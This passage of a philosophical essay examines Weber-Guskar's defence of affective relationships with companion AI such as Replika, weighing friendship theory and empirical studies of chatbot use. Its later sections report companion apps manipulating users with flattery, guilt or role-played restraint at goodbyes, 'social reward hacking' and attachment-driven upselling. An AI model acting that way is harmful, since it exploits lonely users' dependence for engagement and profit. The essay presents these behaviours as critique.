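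Another problem with this definition is that Replika, one of the parties, gets nothing out of the relationship. Weber-Guskar answers that we want both sides to benefit in order to rule out exploitation, so the requirement applies only as far as each side can benefit. Nothing matters to Replika, so nobody can exploit it. Some users try to give something back by teaching their Replika as well as they can, but she thinks it is quite a stretch to say that this benefits the app. Her answer deals with the charge of unfairness, but it doesn't fully remove the contrast with the baby, who can benefit from what its parents do.

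Because Replika is not a moral agent, Weber-Guskar also thinks that some feelings towards it are out of place. Lydia may enjoy their conversations, laugh at a joke or be happy that a bit of advice worked, but she should not feel grateful to Replika, because gratitude presupposes that the other side can act morally and is responsible for what it did. This rule is demanding, since someone who comes out of a bad few weeks after talking to Replika every night will probably feel grateful. She would have to be glad about the app without feeling grateful to it, or else direct her gratitude to the people who made it.

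### What if the machine does feel something?

Weber-Guskar takes P6 for granted, but by 2026 people were openly disputing whether AI systems feel anything. The biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that Anthropic's chatbot Claude may be conscious (ScienceAlert, *Is AI Conscious?*, 2026), while the philosopher Thomas Nagel dismisses the possibility of conscious chatbots (Sandle, *Is artificial intelligence conscious?*, 2026). Ford (*What should AI be to us?*, 2026) reports that in an informal poll at a September conference on AI consciousness in Berkeley, no one denied that current systems might have subjective experiences, though people who attend such a conference are hardly a typical sample. She also mentions studies suggesting that language models have "access consciousness", the ability to access a thought and do something with it. That is not feeling, and even a chatbot that did feel might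 still feel nothing for its user, so these doubts don't yet overturn P6. If P6 were false, C2 would no longer follow, but Weber-Guskar's reply about exploitation would also be in trouble, because a chatbot with feelings that had to be available at all hours and could never leave would be a much more troubling partner than one without.

### Friendship and something less

Most of the philosophical debate is about whether a machine can be a friend. Weber-Guskar defends something less than friendship, so the arguments in that debate apply only partly to her view, and few of them respond to her. The books by Alexis Elder and Sven Nyholm that she quotes came out before her 2021 paper. Weijers and Munn do not cite her, and neither does Coggins, who cites another chapter from the volume that contains hers.

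In the passages that Weber-Guskar quotes, Elder says that friendship seems to require emotional involvement and mutual caring. She worries that elderly people and their caretakers will mistake relief from loneliness for real friendship. Nyholm says that being "virtue friends", friends in Aristotle's most demanding sense, requires mutuality, authenticity, equality and a diversity of interactions. Weber-Guskar can accept all of this, because she denies only that every good affective relationship must meet the requirements for friendship. But Elder's warning still applies, because someone who gets a lesser good may stop looking for friendship.

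Weijers and Munn go further than Weber-Guskar and argue that some people are already friends with chatbots. They deny that friends must have any particular feelings for each other. In one of their examples, Charlie loses a loved one. Shelly, who is emotional, is too distraught to help, while Sam, who feels less, turns up and helps. They also point to people with depersonalisation disorder, who may know that they love their families without being able to feel it. It would be harsh to conclude that these people cannot be anyone's friend. Weijers and Munn therefore require only that friends have positive intentions towards each other and that their interactions are mostly rewarding.

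Weijers and Munn therefore require friendship to be mutual but not to involve feeling, while Weber-Guskar gives up the requirement of mutuality and doesn't call the resulting relationship friendship. Their examples have the same weakness as hers about infants. Sam and the person with depersonalisation disorder still have experiences, and things matter to them, so the examples show only that friends can lack certain warm feelings, not all feelings. Weijers and Munn also need Replika to have intentions and rewards of its own. They argue that having someone's good among its programmed goals is functionally the same as wishing that person well, and that good ratings from users can count as rewards. Weber-Guskar can't use the argument about rewards, because she holds that Replika cannot benefit from anything.

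Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, argues that robots can't be friends. She is replying to philosophers who compare friendship to playing a character, an idea they take from the sociologist Erving Goffman. On their view, a robot that plays the part consistently is as much a friend as a person who does. Coggins uses Goffman's work on "passing", which means hiding an identity that others might punish. She imagines a gay man who passes as straight at the office until he comes out to one colleague he trusts. To do this he has to stop performing, and she thinks people always do something similar when they make a friend. A robot can invent a past, but it has no experiences to disclose, so it can never step out of character.

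Parents can have a good relationship with a newborn, who also has nothing to confide, so this condition applies to friendship but not to every relationship Weber-Guskar defends. But Coggins also says that someone who confides in a robot takes a courageous step that the machine cannot recognise, and so misses the care and compassion that the step deserves. Weber-Guskar lists intimacy, in the sense of having room to express private thoughts and longings, among the relationship goods that Replika offers, and Coggins's point casts doubt on this. If intimacy also requires somebody to understand how hard it was for Lydia to say these things, Replika gives her only the room to say them. Some users, though, may be drawn to Replika because they find it easy to confide in.

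Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher of well-being who wrote *Artificially Yours* (2026), comes closest to Weber-Guskar's position. She sets out her view in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, which does not mention Weber-Guskar. She thinks ideal friends care about each other for their own sake, which chatbots can't do, at least for now. But many human friendships fall short of this ideal and are still useful or enjoyable, and in her view a chatbot can sometimes be good for us in the same way.

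In an interview for MPR News' *Examining the definition of friendship by looking at relationships with AI* (2026), Tiberius gave the example of someone in an anxiety spiral at three in the morning, who can talk to a chatbot without waking or burdening a friend. The host asked whether this was really good for the person or more like going to the fridge for a snack, and Tiberius called that the crucial question. She thinks companion chatbots can be good *for* something but are not good for their own sake. Weber-Guskar agrees with her if she claims only that people benefit from Replika. They disagree if Weber-Guskar claims that relationships with Replika provide relationship goods in Gheaus's full sense, with constitutive value, and she has not yet argued for that claim.

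## Duties to other people and the harms the paper set aside

Even if Karen's affection for Pleo does her no harm, it might be unfair to other people. Weber-Guskar calls this objection the argument from moral negligence and gives two versions. In the first, attachment to a machine distorts a person's sense of what matters, and in the second, it uses up affection that other people need.

### Karen saves the robot

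Weber-Guskar imagines Karen some years later, perhaps separated from her boyfriend and living alone with Pleo, her robot dinosaur. A child is playing with Pleo in front of her house when a car comes towards them. Karen can save only one, and she saves the robot. Without her attachment to it, she would have saved the child, as she should have. Living with Pleo therefore seems to have changed her values for the worse.

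Weber-Guskar rejects a possible defence of Karen based on the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams thought that a person who can save either a partner or a stranger from drowning may simply save the partner, and that stopping to ask whether this is allowed would be "one thought too many". If close relationships create special duties, and Karen has a close relationship with Pleo, she might have a special duty to Pleo. Weber-Guskar replies that the content of a special duty depends on who or what is in the relationship. Williams's example involves only humans, but when one side is a machine, the duty to save a life is stronger than any duty to save a thing.

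Weber-Guskar admits that this ranking is not obvious in every case. It is less clear, for example, whether it would be right to let a very old library full of unique books burn down to save one person, or whether people may rescue their old photographs from a burning home and leave the parakeet. The same doubt could arise about a machine that had lived with its owner for years and "knew" more about her than anyone else did. Weber-Guskar leaves such cases open because they are extreme and, for machines, futuristic. She concludes that attachment to existing machines gives nobody a good reason to rank them above living beings. Karen's attachment will probably change her motives but not what she is morally permitted to do.

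This doesn't quite answer the worry. Critics fear that loving Pleo makes Karen more likely to let the child die, though few would say it makes doing so right. Weber-Guskar partly concedes this when she says that Karen's motives will probably change. A better reply would be that every strong attachment carries this risk. If a man ran into a burning house for his late wife's letters and ignored a neighbour calling for help, we would blame him for the choice, but we wouldn't conclude that he should never have treasured the letters.

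Her reply also assumes that Karen will keep distinguishing clearly between sentient beings and machines. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, give some reason to doubt this. They randomly assigned people to warmer or colder versions of a chatbot. After a month of weekday conversations, those with the warmer versions scored about five points higher on a 100-point measure of belief that AI really is conscious. Most participants still thought it was not. But a person who comes to believe that her machine feels would have a reason, even if a mistaken one, to rank it higher.

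### Affection as a scarce resource

The second version needs no speeding car. Relationships take time, emotional energy and practical effort, and Weber-Guskar cites an estimate that people can be seriously involved with at most five others at once. She sets out the argument like this:

- P7. People need affective relationships with other humans in order to flourish.
- P8. Affective relationships use up limited time and emotional energy.
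- P9. An EAI system can be part of such a relationship but doesn't need one to flourish, because it cannot flourish at all.
- P10. Spending limited resources on something that doesn't need them is a waste.
- P11. So anyone who has an affective relationship with an EAI system is wasting time and emotional energy.
- P12. Wasting something limited is bad.
- C3. So having a relationship with an EAI system is bad.

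Her first reply is that nobody has a right to be loved. People have human rights to food, shelter and bodily integrity, but a neighbour's lonely child has no right to Karen's affection. Some philosophers think children do have a right to be loved, though Weber-Guskar notes that this is contested. Karen therefore neglects no duty when she dotes on a robot instead of the child, even if her doing so may be deplorable.

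This reply doesn't answer C3, by Weber-Guskar's own distinction between moral demands and ethical advice. It shows that Karen breaches no duty, whereas C3 says only that the relationship is bad. Something can be bad without anyone having a right to complain about it, and "deplorable" is hardly weaker than "bad". The reply does answer the charge of *moral* negligence, as she intended, but only for people like the neighbour's child. If Karen had a child of her own and ignored him every evening, whether for Pleo or for golf, he would have a claim on her time even if he had no right to be loved.

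P10 looks easier to dispute, though Weber-Guskar doesn't dispute it. Karen may benefit from her evenings with Pleo even if Pleo doesn't. P10 would also imply that people waste the evenings they spend on a stamp collection, since the stamps need nothing.

Her second reply is that a relationship with a robot doesn't prevent a person from having others, and that a rule about how people must distribute their affection would violate their autonomy. The point about autonomy is persuasive, but the first point is hard to reconcile with P8, which she doesn't dispute. If time and energy are limited, an hour Cheng spends with Azuma replaces something else, though it may replace television rather than time with friends.

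Finally, she doubts P7. Other people can be cruel, so perhaps not everyone needs them in order to flourish. For someone traumatised by child abuse, a relationship with an EAI could be a form of therapy in which they feel neither alone nor threatened. This may well be true, but she had limited the paper to healthy people with no special need for a machine. The argument could exempt trauma survivors and still apply to everyone else, including Karen, Cheng and Lydia.

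### Do companions crowd people out?

The second reply depends on whether people have the machine in addition to human company. Weber-Guskar mostly settled this factual question by stipulating that Karen, Cheng and Lydia do. Researchers have since studied how often this is the case.

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomised trial for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Each person was assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

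People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for where each person had started. The regression coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising and 0.10 for dependence. But participants chose how long to chat, so the trial doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes. Someone having a bad month might both talk to ChatGPT more and see friends less. Fang and colleagues did assign the chatbot's design at random, but its effects were less predictable. People with the expressive voice were less dependent than those who typed, though this difference disappeared with heavy use. The average participant chatted for about five minutes a day, far less contact than someone living with Azuma would have.

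Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, come closer to Cheng's situation. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to fictional and user-made characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. After accounting for in-person time, the researchers found no significant link between chatbot use and well-being. This is what one would expect if companions harm users by replacing time with other people.

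The same result would also appear if people who already spend less time with others turn to chatbots. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person time only at the second survey, so their data cannot show which came first. The associations were small, and nearly two thirds of the original participants had dropped out. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt the claim that a machine is merely an addition.

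Zhang and colleagues also raise a worry much like P11, that when someone turns from family and friends to a chatbot, the family and friends lose company and support too. This is the part of the question that concerns duties to others, and the survey has no data on it because only users answered.

Having other people seems to matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes the same group's earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Heavy use was associated with low well-being among people with small social networks, especially if they had come for companionship. Heavy users who took pride in their use or found it meaningful had good well-being scores. So Weber-Guskar's restriction to people with friends may cover the users least at risk, and it leaves out those with the most reason to want a companion.

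Some findings are more encouraging. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experimental evidence that companions reduce loneliness, and a study in which Replika users reported fewer suicidal thoughts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) lists a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming than the companion.

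The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives the best evidence on the effects of a companion's warmth, because the researchers varied warmth directly. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or showing interest in the user. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended and more strongly wished to seek AI companionship in future.

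Kirk and colleagues looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as an early sign of dependency. By their estimate, one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. Among those who also talked about emotional topics, it was one for every 11. Over a month, warmth did not measurably improve or worsen people's loneliness, depression or general well-being.

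*AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), a report published in September 2026 by Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, leaves open whether the benefits of AI companions outweigh the harms. It draws on a workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic, itself a maker of chatbots. The report lists reduced loneliness, a safe place to explore one's identity and low-stakes practice of social skills among the possible benefits, and dependency, isolation and manipulation among the harms. It recommends designing companions as a practice ground for human relationships, not as a replacement for them. If companions can work that way, time with a machine could leave people with more affection for others, which would count against P11.

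### When Replika changed

Weber-Guskar lists "an unquestionable steadiness of attention" among the things an EAI can offer, as long as the power is on and the technology works. In February 2023, the attention changed even though the technology was still working.

Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. Luka, the company behind the app, responded by removing erotic role-play everywhere. It had been an optional feature for paying users. About half of all users had a romantic relationship with their Replika. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered, "let's change the subject." Users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February restore their old companions.

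De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the tone of 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 afterwards, while positive posts rose from about 23 to 60. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), the share of posts about mental health rose fivefold but remained small, going from 0.13% to 0.65%. People who post on a Replika forum are presumably more attached to the chatbot than most users.

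De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 people from such forums and found that they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not closer than to a close relative. For people this attached, the app is hardly just a supplement to human relationships.

The erotic role-play episode was unusual, but smaller changes were common. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) describes what users called "post-update blues". After an update, their Replikas lost memories, spoke differently or became emotionally unavailable for a few hours to a couple of months.

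So users get steadiness only for as long as the company chooses to provide it. This also complicates Weber-Guskar's point that an EAI cannot give anyone the joy and fear of a partner who is free to leave. The Replika users had the fear, because they could lose their companion at any moment, but not the joy, because it had never chosen to stay.

### Products that profit from attachment

Luka was trying to satisfy a regulator, but in *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companion apps tend to work against their users even when nothing goes wrong. People come to an app because they are lonely, while the company earns more the longer they stay and the more they depend on the app. Up to a point, both sides gain from a good product. But the company loses money when a user feels better, makes friends and cancels the subscription. Muldoon and Parke call this the engagement–wellbeing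 paradox.

Later work describes how commercial incentives shape companion apps. The companions flatter users and agree with them because conflict drives people away. Many apps are free at first but charge for romance or a richer personality, so companies can sell upgrades by deepening users' attachment. Some users received a voice message from their companion that they hadn't requested, presented as an intimate first, and had to pay to hear it. Luka has aimed advertisements at lonely men and at people who suffered childhood trauma. Weber-Guskar thought the second group might benefit most from such companions.

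Muldoon and Parke offer a theory with examples but don't measure how many users it fits, and they acknowledge that it doesn't fit all of them. But other researchers have found similar tactics. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika reviews, quotes a user whose companion skipped the greeting and went straight to a $110 subscription for nude pictures. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also lists an audit of six major companion apps. Five responded to goodbyes with manipulation, such as guilt or role-played physical restraint, which kept people talking longer.

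Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that it is not enough to optimise a companion to give users what they want, because the relationship itself changes what they want. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to get longer chats or better ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a system trained to win approval can learn to flatter.

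They propose judging companions by three basic psychological needs, for competence, autonomy and connection with others, and each raises a dilemma that they don't resolve. The first is whether Azuma should please Cheng tonight or challenge him for the sake of who he wants to be in five years. The second is how his choices can remain his own when she helps to shape them. The third is how much she should do for him, given that he may stop bothering with people. The second dilemma complicates Weber-Guskar's appeal to autonomy. Cheng has a right to spend his evenings as he likes, but Azuma's makers may by now have partly shaped what he likes.

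The third also concerns other people. In an interview for Laine Perfas's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), the psychologist Anat Perry points out that a friend will sometimes tell you that you did something wrong and need to apologise. If an AI companion never does this, the person who is owed an apology may not get one.

### Are these harms only contingent?

Weber-Guskar would probably answer that none of this affects her thesis, because she asked what a relationship with an EAI necessarily involves and set aside contingent consequences and misuse. Karen paid for Pleo once, so its maker gains nothing if she stays up late with it. A charity could run a companion that encourages people to log off and call a friend.

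This is logically right, and Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) inadvertently support it in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. They count a companion as harmful if people are worse off with it than with no companion, or than with a more responsibly designed one. Harm that appears only in the second comparison is avoidable by definition, so it can't be an objection to all such relationships. The causal evidence is also limited. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, finds little scientific support so far for general claims that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population.

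But one of her assumptions is part of her own argument. In defending one-sided affection, she says there is no reason to call it inappropriate *as long as* its object does not act directly against the person's interests. Her defence therefore covers real companions only if they meet that condition. An app that makes Lydia feel guilty for saying goodnight doesn't meet it. Weber-Guskar could say that the company, not the app, is acting against Lydia. Yet on her view the app has no will of its own, so its conduct comes entirely from what the company built and what it learned from its users.

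She also says she prefers to consider the systems people already live with instead of distant possibilities. Many of those systems encourage dependence because of how the company makes money, so the dependence is much less accidental than a power cut. Playing cards for money is not wrong in principle, but someone deciding whether to go to a casino should know that the house sets the odds. Similarly, her argument can show that Cheng's fondness for Azuma need not involve a mistake or a wrong, but he may still need to know who profits from it before he brings Azuma home.

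Her point about autonomy is also more limited than it looks. It gives a reason to oppose rules about how Cheng directs his affection, but not rules about what Azuma's manufacturer may do to keep it.
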